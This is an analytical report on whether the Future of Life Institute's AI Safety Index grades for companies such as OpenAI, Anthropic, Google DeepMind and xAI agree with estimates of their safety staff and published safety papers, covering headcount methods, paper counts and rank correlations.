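By July 2026, FLI had also cut the Governance sheet's coverage of the 2024 departures to part of one recap sentence, which mentioned "safety-driven resignations." The Superalignment departures were more than 24 months old by then, so they no longer got the double weight that FLI asks reviewers to give recent evidence. OpenAI's Governance grade could therefore recover over time even if the company never replaced the researchers.

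### xAI was already at the bottom

xAI reported having four safety staff in 2025. Losing even two of them would have halved the group, a larger proportional loss than Fortune reported at OpenAI. But xAI's Existential Safety grade was an F both before and after the reported losses of early 2026.

xAI's grade in Existential Safety could not fall any further because it was already an F, the lowest possible grade, in July 2025. Statisticians call this a floor effect. xAI's score was 0.23, which is what a company gets if one of three reviewers gives it a D- and the other two give it an F. If all three had given it an F, the score would have dropped to zero, but the letter would have stayed the same and xAI's overall score would have fallen by only 0.04.

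FLI's written advice to xAI did change between the editions. In December 2025 FLI recommended that the company broaden its risk assessments, consolidate its safety framework and allow more testing before release. In July 2026 the first recommendation was to "Build a substantial safety team."

This is at least as likely to be a response to xAI's silence as to the departures. xAI had also stopped answering FLI's survey, including the question about safety teams, and a company that loses its safety team would look the same to FLI as one that stops talking about it. The sheets on Existential Safety and Governance don't mention any departures from xAI's safety staff.

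xAI's overall grade had room to fall, and it went from a D to an F. Very little of this can have come from Existential Safety. Even if xAI's score there fell from the very top of the F range to zero, that would account for 0.12 of the 0.52 points it lost overall. At least 0.40 came from the other five domains.

Refusing the survey doesn't explain xAI's fall very well either. FLI counts survey participation as one of ten indicators in Information Sharing, where xAI went from a C to a D. But Z.ai answered both surveys and still fell from a C- to a D in that domain, while DeepSeek answered neither and fell from a C- to a D-. In Governance, all three companies went from a D to an F. DeepSeek also fell slightly more overall than xAI, though its survey participation didn't change.

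The simplest explanation is that the July panel graded the weaker companies more harshly in several domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud lost less overall than xAI, partly because their Current Harms grades rose while xAI's stayed at F. This pattern neither shows nor rules out a loss of safety staff at xAI.

Safety Frameworks is the exception, because xAI's grade fell from a D+ to a D while Z.ai and DeepSeek kept the same grades. xAI had last updated its framework in August 2025, before either edition, so reviewers gave the same text a lower grade. A stricter reading is a more likely reason than xAI's lack of a safety team, because the reviewers' comments on the framework concern its lack of clear decision-making authority and oversight.

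Alibaba Cloud's Safety Frameworks grade rose from an F to a D-, and FLI mentions dedicated safety teams as a reason. Signing China's voluntary safety commitments can't fully explain the rise, because DeepSeek had signed them too and still got an F. This is the best example of a grade changing with staffing between the two editions, but the reviewers rewarded Alibaba Cloud for having teams, and FLI presents no evidence that those teams had grown since December.

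### Meta as a possible case of growth

A valid resourcing grade should also rise when a company adds safety staff. None of the leading companies reported a headcount in July 2026, so there is no documented increase to check against the grades. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research," but gave it the same D as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

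Meta comes closest to a case of staffing growth. It did not answer the survey for the December edition, but it did for July, naming two teams that work on safety and security. Its new safety framework, dated April 2026, includes a Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's Chief AI Officer is supposed to give the director enough "human, financial, and computational resources" to assess and reduce risks.

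This is evidence of a better organized safety effort, and perhaps a larger one. Existing employees could fill the named teams, and Meta gives no number or budget for the resources it promises, so it may only have started describing what it already had.

The reviewers credited Meta with beginning to engage with the risks of very advanced AI, and its Safety Frameworks grade rose from a D+ to a C-. Its overall score rose by 0.22, more than any other company's, but its Existential Safety grade remained an F.

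An F can hide improvements as well as losses. Meta's Existential Safety score was 0.33 in July 2025, so it could have doubled by July 2026 without reaching the 0.7 needed for a D-. Reviewers also had a reason to keep the grade low, because the same framework had weakened Meta's commitments. It replaced an instruction to stop development at the most dangerous capability level with one to "Develop with Mitigations." A single letter grade can't show whether a company hired more safety staff while loosening its rules or changed nothing.

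### The meaning of an F changed

Comparisons with grades from before December 2025 have another problem, because the Future of Life Institute reworded its grading scale for Existential Safety again after July 2025. Under the July 2025 scale, reviewers predicted whether a company's strategy would prevent catastrophic risks, and an F meant that it was unlikely to. Under the July 2026 scale, they mostly judge the quality of the plan. An F now means "No credible strategy," a D means a weak strategy with "vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control," and the description of a B mentions preventing catastrophe.

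Suppose a company has a serious but unfinished research program that a reviewer thinks will probably fail. The reviewer should give the company an F on the July 2025 scale but could reasonably give it a D on the July 2026 scale, so its grade could rise by a full point without the company hiring anyone.

OpenAI's grade rose from an F in July 2025 to a D in December, then to a D+. The new wording, the changes in the panel and new evidence about its research could each have produced a rise of this size, so the rise alone is not enough to conclude that OpenAI followed FLI's advice and rebuilt its safety teams within a year.

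The new wording could also have lowered grades. A strict reader of the July 2026 scale could have given even the top three companies an F, since the reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of them. We can't assume that the rewording raised every company's score, let alone by the same amount.

If the new wording was already in use in December 2025, it can't explain any of the changes between that edition and the next. If FLI introduced it in July 2026, it may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI moved up. Either way, the change undermines FLI's claim that keeping its indicators "largely stable" lets readers track companies over time, because the same letter grade may mean different things in different editions.

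Comparing companies within each edition avoids some of this, because the same scale applies to all of them. In July 2025 OpenAI was slightly behind Google DeepMind in Existential Safety. In December they had the same letter grade, and in July 2026 OpenAI was a step ahead. If these grades track resourcing, OpenAI's safety effort grew relative to Google DeepMind's over that year. Neither company gave FLI the staff numbers that could confirm this.

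### Tests for the next edition

FLI describes the index as biannual and released its first and third editions in December, so the fifth is due around the end of 2026. It should be a better test than the fourth, because the events since July may be larger and involve companies whose grades can still fall.

The most important event is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. OpenAI listed Preparedness first among the safety subteams and projects it reported to FLI for the July edition, so its answer to the next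 survey, if it gives one, should help settle the dispute.

The technology news site CTech also lists Johannes Heidecke among OpenAI's recent departures. OpenAI had named him to FLI as one of the two leaders of its technical safety teams. Losing a leader may greatly affect the quality of the work, even though it reduces headcount by only one.

Two resignations in the fall are also a poor reason to change a resourcing grade, since neither company's allocation depends much on one person. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. Both resignations drew attention to how the companies treat safety, and reviewers could reasonably take them into account under Governance.

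If the upcoming Existential Safety grades follow allocation, the two resignations should barely affect them, and OpenAI's score should fall relative to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's only if the changes to Preparedness reduced the staff or compute available for safety work. A sharp drop for Anthropic after one researcher left would suggest that reviewers were responding to publicity. To tell these possibilities apart, FLI would have to publish exact domain scores again, as it did in its first two editions, because a company whose score fell from 1.69 to 1.30 would still get a D+.

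## Do the grades agree with headcounts from professional profiles?

Staffing changes can show whether a company's grade changes when the size of its safety staff does. A simpler test is whether the companies with more safety staff at a given time get better grades. This requires headcounts, which the leading companies don't publish, so outsiders have to estimate them. Among the three top-graded companies, OpenAI has the largest safety staff in one recent estimate and the smallest in another.

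### The Bloomberg count

The larger estimate comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. On 18 March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She wrote that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful. She based this on what she called "a rough estimate" of how the companies are staffed.

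Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Mentat lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and cites reports of two or three at xAI, but gives no separate figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

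If all these figures belong to the same count, subtraction leaves about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, which would be fewer than OpenAI has alone. This would be surprising, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing it was too casual about safety, as Olson (2026) had noted a month earlier in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*.

A broad definition of safety work might explain it. Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and "safety role" as undefined, and points out that alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Olson may have searched LinkedIn, asked the companies or combined earlier reports. Without knowing the method, nobody can repeat the count to check it.

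None of the four companies seems to have responded to the column with its own number. A few weeks later, FLI asked for safety headcounts in its April survey, and none of the four gave one.

### How a profile count works

Outside analysts usually count a company's staff from professional profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. An analyst picks a date and lists everyone who names the company as their current employer. The analyst then searches those profiles for words such as "alignment," "interpretability" and "red team," and decides from the job titles which of the matches do safety work. After removing duplicates, such as a person who appears under both Google and Google DeepMind, the analyst divides the number of safety staff by the company's total staff. The total should come from the same site on the same date, so that employees without a profile are missing from both numbers.

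Job titles are probably the biggest problem with counting safety staff from professional profiles. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's main team for extreme risks was recruiting for a role that *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* describes as "member of technical staff." AI companies give the same title to people who speed up training or improve a model's coding. A search for safety words will miss a safety researcher who lists only this title. If one company uses specific titles and another uses general ones, the first will appear to have more safety staff even when the two teams are the same size.

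Searches also find people who don't belong in the count. A search for "alignment" would have found all seven members of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, though their job was not alignment research. Any who hadn't edited their profile after the team closed in February 2026 would still have matched in March. Seven extra people make little difference to a count of 200 but a large one to a count of 15 or 30.

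Out-of-date profiles are a general problem. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) mentions that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, also resigned that February. People often take months to update their profiles after leaving or starting a job. In normal times these errors partly cancel out. But when many safety researchers leave at once, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the count will be too high when an accurate one would be most useful.

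The method hardly works for Chinese companies because LinkedIn has closed its service in mainland China. This affects Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which make up a third of the companies FLI grades.

Profiles also don't show how people divide their time between safety and product work. The two are becoming harder to separate, even inside dedicated safety teams. Google DeepMind's team expects to spend a growing fraction of its effort applying its research, mainly to align and control the company's models. An analyst could reasonably count that as either safety or product work.

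Job advertisements avoid the problem of outdated profiles, but they measure hiring plans instead of existing staff. Epoch AI analyzed open roles at leading AI companies, including the four in Olson's count. Within a year, sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of safety roles.

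The sales figures still matter when calculating safety's share of total staff, because a company that hires hundreds of salespeople lowers that share without taking anyone off safety work. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had 200 safety staff and added none, their share would drop from 4.4 to 2.5 percent. Safety's share of technical staff would be more informative, but outsiders would have to estimate the number of technical staff too.

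### A lower estimate from 2025

Six months before the Bloomberg column, McAleese (2025) estimated the size of the whole AI safety field, including universities and nonprofits, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The estimate for technical work was about 600 FTEs at 67 active organizations, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral were not on the list of technical organizations. A second list, for policy and other non-technical work, added ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

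The estimate relies only partly on profiles. Stephen McAleese found organizations through Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and made what he described as an intuitive guess at each organization's size. He counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, which excludes a researcher who splits the week evenly between ordinary model evaluation and alignment.

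Some readers found the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small. He replied that he had estimated them partly from the companies' research agendas and output, and that his estimates could be too low because both companies were growing fast.

For Google DeepMind, a figure from the company supports the objection. In August 2024 its safety researchers published an overview of their work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. When a reader asked how large the team was, the reply was that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible," depending on how the team is defined. It had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. McAleese's 30 is therefore the bottom of a range that was already a year old, for a team that had been growing fast. Even the upper figure of 50 left out people working on present-day safety or on defending models against attacks.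 Google DeepMind also had a separate group for the safety training of its Gemini models.

No figure from Anthropic is available to compare with the estimate of 40. People at two other organizations checked their own entries and found errors in opposite directions. McAleese listed 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on governance of the most advanced AI. If the entries for companies are off by similar factors, the real number at Anthropic could be between about 10 and 70.

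The data also can't show whether any company's team has grown. McAleese's dataset has one number per organization, and his model applies that number to every year since the organization was founded. The model therefore assumes that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

### Did OpenAI go from 15 safety staff to 200?

The available figures vary more for OpenAI than for any other company.

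| Company | Earlier figure | McAleese, September 2025 | Mentat's summary of Olson, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30 before the 2024 departures | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic | None | 40 | About 170 together with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 in August 2024 | 30 | About 170 together with Anthropic |
| xAI | 4 in 2025 | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Meta | None | 5 | Not counted |

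Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) attributes the figure of about 30 AGI safety researchers to Daniel Kokotajlo. About 16 remained after that year's departures, which is close to McAleese's figure of 15 a year later.

Read in order, the figures suggest that OpenAI lost half its safety researchers in 2024, stayed at that level through 2025, and then hired about 185 people in six months. The last step is hard to believe, because hiring on that scale would have been good publicity, yet OpenAI did not mention it when FLI asked about its safety teams in the spring.

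The counts are much more likely to cover different jobs. Kokotajlo was talking about AGI safety, while a count of everyone in a "safety role" could include people who build filters for harmful requests, investigate misuse or write usage policies. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and may well need a hundred or more people for this work. The company probably also had more than 15 researchers on long-term safety in 2025. It listed eight subteams and projects for FLI the following spring, and 15 people would have meant about two for each. Some growth is quite possible, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

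The wider count raises some companies' numbers far more than others'. Olson's figure for OpenAI is about 13 times McAleese's, but her implied figure for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together is only 2.4 times his. This moves OpenAI from third place to first. Anyone testing the grades against headcounts therefore has to decide first whether a person who builds filters for ChatGPT counts as safety staff.

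FLI's definitions separate product safety from research on extreme risks, so the narrower count is probably the better one to compare with this grade. If most of the 200 people Olson counted work on product safety, her count is a poor check on this grade, though it might suit a grade for how well companies prevent current harms.

### Ranking by number of staff

The grades seem to agree quite well with the headcounts if we use McAleese's estimate and the nearest earlier edition of the index, from July 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still published exact domain scores then, so we can rank all the companies. The December 2025 grades below come from FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

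| Company | Rank by McAleese's number | Existential Safety score, July 2025 | Rank by Olson's number | Existential Safety grade, Dec 2025 | Existential Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1.00 | 2 or 3 | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 0.77 | 2 or 3 | D | D |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | D | D+ |
| Meta | 4 | 0.33 | Not counted | F | F |
| xAI | Not listed | 0.23 | 4 | F | F |

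The July 2025 scores rank the companies in the same order as McAleese's numbers. His list doesn't include xAI, but if we count it as fifth, the chance that two random orders of the five companies would match is 1 in 120, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

But both rankings draw on published research. McAleese used it in part to estimate staff numbers, and the sheets FLI gave its reviewers included counts of each company's safety papers. A company that published a lot would have gained in both rankings, whatever the size of its team. The match is therefore good evidence that both rankings reflect visible research, but weaker evidence that either reflects staff numbers.

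The order also depends on small differences. Google DeepMind was 0.10 points ahead of OpenAI, and Meta was 0.10 ahead of xAI. This domain probably had three reviewers, in which case either pair would have tied if one reviewer had changed a single grade by one step.

Olson's count fits the July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) better. Her numbers are compatible with the order of the grades as long as Anthropic has more safety staff than Google DeepMind. FLI kept gathering evidence until June, so the reviewers could have read her column before they graded.

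Together, the two comparisons don't show that OpenAI's grade followed a change in its staffing, as a valid resourcing grade should, because most of the apparent change comes from a difference in what people counted. In the 2025 count, OpenAI had the fewest safety staff of the three leaders, and it received the lowest score of the three. In the 2026 count, it had the most safety staff, and it shared the top grade. Showing that the grade followed staffing would require counting OpenAI's staff in both years by the same method.

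The December 2025 grades are the only ones in the table that came shortly before Olson's column, so the column can't have influenced them. They hardly help, though, because all three leaders got a D. If OpenAI really had more safety staff than the other two combined, the letter grades did not reflect the difference.

### Ranking by share of staff

Calculating the share of employees who work on safety requires total staff numbers, which are also uncertain. Olson's February column put Anthropic at roughly 2,000 employees, while Intelligibberish put it at about 1,500 in March.

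The uncertainty doesn't affect the order under McAleese's estimate. The 40 safety staff he estimates for Anthropic are 2 to 2.7 percent of its employees, and the 15 he estimates for OpenAI are 0.3 percent. Google DeepMind falls in between if it has between 2,000 and 9,000 employees, which seems safe to assume. These percentages are too low because they divide 2025 safety staff by 2026 totals, but the order would change only if the three companies had grown at very different rates. Ranking by share therefore gives the same order as ranking by number, and matches the July 2025 scores equally well.

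Ranking the companies by Olson's count takes more guesswork. OpenAI's 200 safety staff are about 4.4 percent of its workforce. If Google DeepMind's team kept growing at its 2023 rate after August 2024, it had roughly 50 to 85 people by March 2026, which leaves 85 to 120 of the combined 170 for Anthropic. That is between 4 and 8 percent of Anthropic's staff, assuming it has 1,500 to 2,000 employees, so Anthropic probably ranks first by share and OpenAI second.

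This calculation uses Google DeepMind's narrow definition of its own team. If Olson's count also included the people who do safety training for Gemini, more of the 170 would be at Google DeepMind and fewer at Anthropic, and OpenAI could rank first by share as well as by number. A published safety headcount for Anthropic would resolve most of this uncertainty.

If Anthropic does come first, the order by share is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the same as the order of FLI's overall scores for December 2025. This match is weak evidence. Five-sixths of the overall score comes from domains other than Existential Safety. An analyst could also choose from 24 comparisons, given two headcounts, two ways to rank them, three editions of the index, and either the domain grade or the overall grade. These comparisons overlap heavily, but someone who tried them all would still have a good chance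 of finding a perfect match by accident.

### How much four companies can show

If we accept Olson's count and split the 170 evenly between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the correlation between headcounts and the December 2025 Existential Safety grades is 0.74, counting a D as 1.0 and an F as zero. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no such relationship. Researchers who validate tests would usually consider 0.74 a very good result.

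The correlation means very little here. With four data points, the usual 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about -0.76 to 0.99. The correlation also depends entirely on xAI, because the other three companies have the same grade and no correlation can be calculated from them alone. The grades matched the headcounts only in putting xAI last, which a random ranking of four companies would do a quarter of the time.

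Comparing four companies can reveal a gross failure in the grade. If xAI, with two or three safety staff, had scored above companies with dozens, we could have concluded that the grade does not measure staffing. xAI did not, so the grade passes this minimal test. The comparison can't show whether a company with 100 safety staff should expect a better grade than one with 50, or whether reviewers respond to the number of safety staff or to their share of the workforce. To answer those questions, we would need companies in the middle, such as Meta, and grades that distinguish them from the companies at the bottom.

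Even the result for xAI is not fully independent, because reviewers could have learned from the company's 2025 survey answer that its team was tiny, well before Olson counted it.

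## Do the grades agree with paper counts and author lists?

Papers ought to be easier to count than people, because each has a date, a title and a list of names that anyone can check. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives its reviewers a count of each company's safety papers, and the three companies with the most papers get the best Existential Safety grades. This agreement gives the grades little independent support, because the reviewers saw the counts before they graded. The counts are also a poor guide to staffing. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the number of safety papers has moved in the opposite direction to the number of safety researchers.

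### Where the paper counts come from

In September 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The report covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. IAPS went through the companies' websites and searched the preprint server arXiv for safety terms in titles. It counted a paper if a company had posted it on its website or if its first author gave one of the companies as an affiliation.

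They found 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about improving the human feedback that companies use to train models, 19 about interpretability, 10 about making models robust to unusual inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. The other 11 fell into five smaller categories. None were about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers.

The first version of the study had only 61 papers because errors in the code had excluded others. The summary page on IAPS's website, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives the old number. So three researchers studying only three companies through public documents at first missed almost a quarter of the papers.

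Even a complete count of papers misses research that companies don't publish. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies may not publish because the results might help competitors or foreign governments, or because the researchers might not want the trouble of writing a paper. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, but a paper on how a company defends its models could help attackers. So if two companies have equally large safety teams, and one works mostly on interpretability and the other mostly on defenses, the first will probably publish more.

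Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch built his own list partly from the IAPS one, and Delaney and Guest helped him find papers. In *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, the post that introduced the list, he described himself as pickier than IAPS and more focused on existential risk. He acknowledged that he mostly ignored papers that companies had written with outside researchers, that his choices about what to include were "somewhat inconsistent," and that the spreadsheet was "currently unreliable."

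Stein-Perlman wanted safety researchers to score each paper so he could compare companies on quality as well as quantity. He gave up, largely because he expected trouble finding scorers. His count therefore gives a short paper by two people the same weight as a paper that took thirty people a year. He also thought smaller companies deserved more credit for the same amount of research, but found company size too hard to measure.

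FLI adopted this list for its July 2025 edition and has since extended it, up to 31 May 2026 for the latest edition.

### FLI's totals and an unexplained revision

These are the totals that FLI gave its reviewers in each of the last three editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 34 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 28 | 30 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 19 | 28 |
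| Meta | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 2 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0 |

All the totals start in 2023, so they should grow with each edition, while the figures for past years should stay about the same. The July 2026 edition breaks the totals down by year as follows, with the July 2025 figure in parentheses where the figure for a past year has changed.

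| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 (was 12) | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 (was 7) | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Between the two editions, Anthropic's count for 2023 fell from 12 to 7, and OpenAI's count for 2024 rose from 7 to 12. No other figure for 2023 or 2024 changed among the four companies that had papers in both editions. The swap looks like a copying error, and the Future of Life Institute gives no explanation beside the table.

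The December 2025 table helps to date the change, although it has its own mistake. The Future of Life Institute had reordered the companies' columns since July and updated the totals, but it seems to have pasted in the old yearly figures in their old order, so OpenAI's yearly figures appeared under xAI. The table therefore showed OpenAI with 19 papers in total but none in any year, and xAI with 12 across the three years but a total of zero.

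The December totals are still usable, because FLI's data probably already included the higher figure of 12 OpenAI papers for 2024. If OpenAI had 2 papers in 2023 and 7 in 2024, its total of 19 would mean 10 papers in 2025 by early November, but the July 2026 table has only 9 for the whole of 2025. With 12 papers in 2024, OpenAI would have had 5 by early November and 4 more by the end of the year, which matches the table.

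Anthropic's total supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. If it had 12 papers in 2023, it must have published 9 in about the last seven weeks of 2025, after only 2 in the previous five months. If it had 7 papers in 2023, it must have published 4 in those last weeks, after 7 in the previous five months.

FLI took its July 2025 figures from the list as it stood in mid-June, and Stein-Perlman may have revised the list afterward, dropping five Anthropic papers and adding five from OpenAI. Someone could also have mixed up two cells before December and calculated the totals from the incorrect figures. If the old figures were right, the July 2026 totals should be 51 for Anthropic and 23 for OpenAI, and the companies would still rank in the same order.

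Because of the misplaced columns in December, the yearly figures showed no safety research from OpenAI since 2023. OpenAI still got a D, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the reviewers must have used the totals, relied on what they already knew, or given the paper count little weight. We can't tell whether the 12 extra papers helped xAI, because it got an F and FLI didn't publish the exact score.

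### More papers from fewer researchers

In 2024, OpenAI lost about half of its AGI safety researchers, but its count of safety papers rose from 2 to either 7 or 12. An analyst who used papers to estimate staffing would have concluded that its safety effort had at least tripled.

Part of the explanation is the delay between research and publication. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, and much of its work would not have been ready to publish until 2024. Some of it came out after the people who did it had left. In June 2024, for example, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper on finding interpretable features inside GPT-4. Its nine authors include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both left the month before.

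If delay were the whole explanation, the departures should have reduced the number of papers in 2025. OpenAI published 9 papers that year, which is a drop if the disputed earlier figure is 12 but an increase if it is 7.

The papers can also come from people outside the group that shrank. Fortune's figure of about 30 covered AGI safety researchers, while FLI counts relevant papers from anyone at the company. *Deliberative Alignment*, for example, is a December 2024 paper on training OpenAI's reasoning models to think through safety rules before they answer. Research like this also improves the product, so a company has a commercial reason to continue it after its long-term safety team breaks up. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about human feedback, their largest category, whose main technique was developed for safety but also made models more helpful to users.

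Google DeepMind's count fell instead, from 13 safety papers in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, although its AGI safety team said in August 2024 that it had grown by more than a third in each of the first two years. Publication policy is a likely reason. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers overall between 2023 and 2024. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back research to stay competitive, and add that it had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini models.

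At the two companies for which we have some evidence of how staffing changed, the paper count moved in the opposite direction from staffing. Grading on paper counts could therefore have raised OpenAI's grade in the year it lost staff and lowered Google DeepMind's while its team grew. Neither case is conclusive, because the yearly paper counts are small and the staff figures are rough.

### Why a correlation of 0.84 means little

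The usual way to check whether two rankings agree is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. Companies that tie share the average of the places they occupy. For the July 2026 edition, the ranks are:

| Company | Papers | Rank by papers | Existential Safety grade | Rank by grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | D+ | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2 | D | 3 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 3 | D+ | 1.5 |
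| Meta | 9 | 4 | F | 6.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 5 | F | 6.5 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 each | 7.5 each | F | 6.5 each |

The average rank in both columns is 5. To get the correlation, we subtract 5 from every rank, multiply each company's two differences together, and add up the products, which gives 40.5. We then divide by the square root of 55 × 42, where 55 and 42 are the sums of the squared differences in each column. The correlation is 0.84.

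Nearly all of this high correlation comes from the same three companies being at the top of both lists. However we shuffle the paper counts among Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the correlation stays between 0.81 and 0.87. For those three companies alone it is exactly 0, because Google DeepMind has the second-most papers and the lowest grade of the three. The six companies with an F add no information about whether more papers earn a better grade, because they all got the same letter, even though Meta has nine papers and Mistral has none.

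The 0.84 correlation is also circular. Reviewers base this grade on four indicators, including the paper count, which was in their grading sheet, so some correlation was guaranteed. FLI's summary attributes the leaders' higher grades partly to their research record.

We can partly avoid this problem by comparing grades with papers published after the reviewers graded. The July 2025 edition is the best starting point because it has exact scores. We can subtract its paper counts for 2025 from the later counts to estimate roughly how many papers each company published over the following year.

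| Company | Existential Safety score, July 2025 | Papers before the July 2025 edition | Papers added for the rest of 2025 and early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.00 | 32 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | 28 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 0.67 | 12 | 11 |
| Meta | 0.33 | 6 | 3 |
| xAI | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores predicted the order of the four companies that published anything. This is better evidence than the 0.84, because the reviewers couldn't have seen papers that hadn't been written yet. But the scores did no better than the earlier paper counts in the sheet, which predicted the same order. The order is also uncertain, because Google DeepMind was only one paper ahead of OpenAI, and some of the added papers may be older ones that the list had missed.

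The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names AI Lab Watch's "Boosting safety research" category as the source of its paper counts, so the scores in that category are not independent support for the counts. In July 2025 the category ranked Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, the same order as FLI's counts. For the six companies that appear in both, the rank correlation is 0.99. AI Lab Watch gives companies credit for publishing research, so its scores naturally agree with its own list of published research. The only difference in order is that DeepSeek scored above xAI although neither had any papers, probably because DeepSeek releases the weights of its best models.

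Strauss and colleagues' data isn't fully independent either, because they filled gaps in their collection with papers that Delaney and colleagues had found. All the main counts of company safety papers therefore share some source data, and an error in the IAPS collection could have spread to the others.

The correlation also changes if we rank companies by the share of their papers that are about safety. Strauss and colleagues count 62 generative AI papers from Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025, 64 from OpenAI, and 969 from Google DeepMind. If we divide FLI's July 2025 counts of safety papers by these totals, safety makes up roughly half of Anthropic's papers, a fifth of OpenAI's and 3 percent of Google DeepMind's.

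The percentages are rough, because the two sources cover different periods and count coauthored papers differently, and the 969 includes papers from the rest of Google. The order is probably right, though, and it matches the July 2026 grades better. The rank correlation for the top three rises from 0 to 0.87, but with only three companies, changing the measure can produce almost any result.

### How author lists could produce a headcount

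Counting the names on the papers would bring us closer to staffing than counting the papers does. Unlike a professional profile, an author list shows that a researcher has worked on safety even if their job title is only "member of technical staff."

An analyst would collect every paper on an agreed list for one year, record all the authors, and merge duplicates so that someone with five papers counts once. Merging requires care because the spelling of a name can vary. Strauss and colleagues' bibliography lists an OpenAI researcher as "Alec Helyar" in one entry and "Alec Heylar" in another, which a simple program would count as two people.

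Next, the analyst would remove everyone who worked elsewhere, using the affiliation printed on the paper because people may have changed employers since. Many cases are unclear. The Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, funds people to do four months of safety research with mentors from the company. Each fellow could count as an outsider, as a staff member, or as a third of a staff member.

Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers with at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. When they credited each company only for its share of a paper's authors, so that a company with two of four authors got half a paper, the total fell to 255. About a third of the credit therefore belonged to outside coauthors.

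This fractional credit corrects a paper count, but it doesn't produce a headcount. If two OpenAI employees write a paper with eight academics, OpenAI gets 0.2 of a paper, but a headcount should include both of them.

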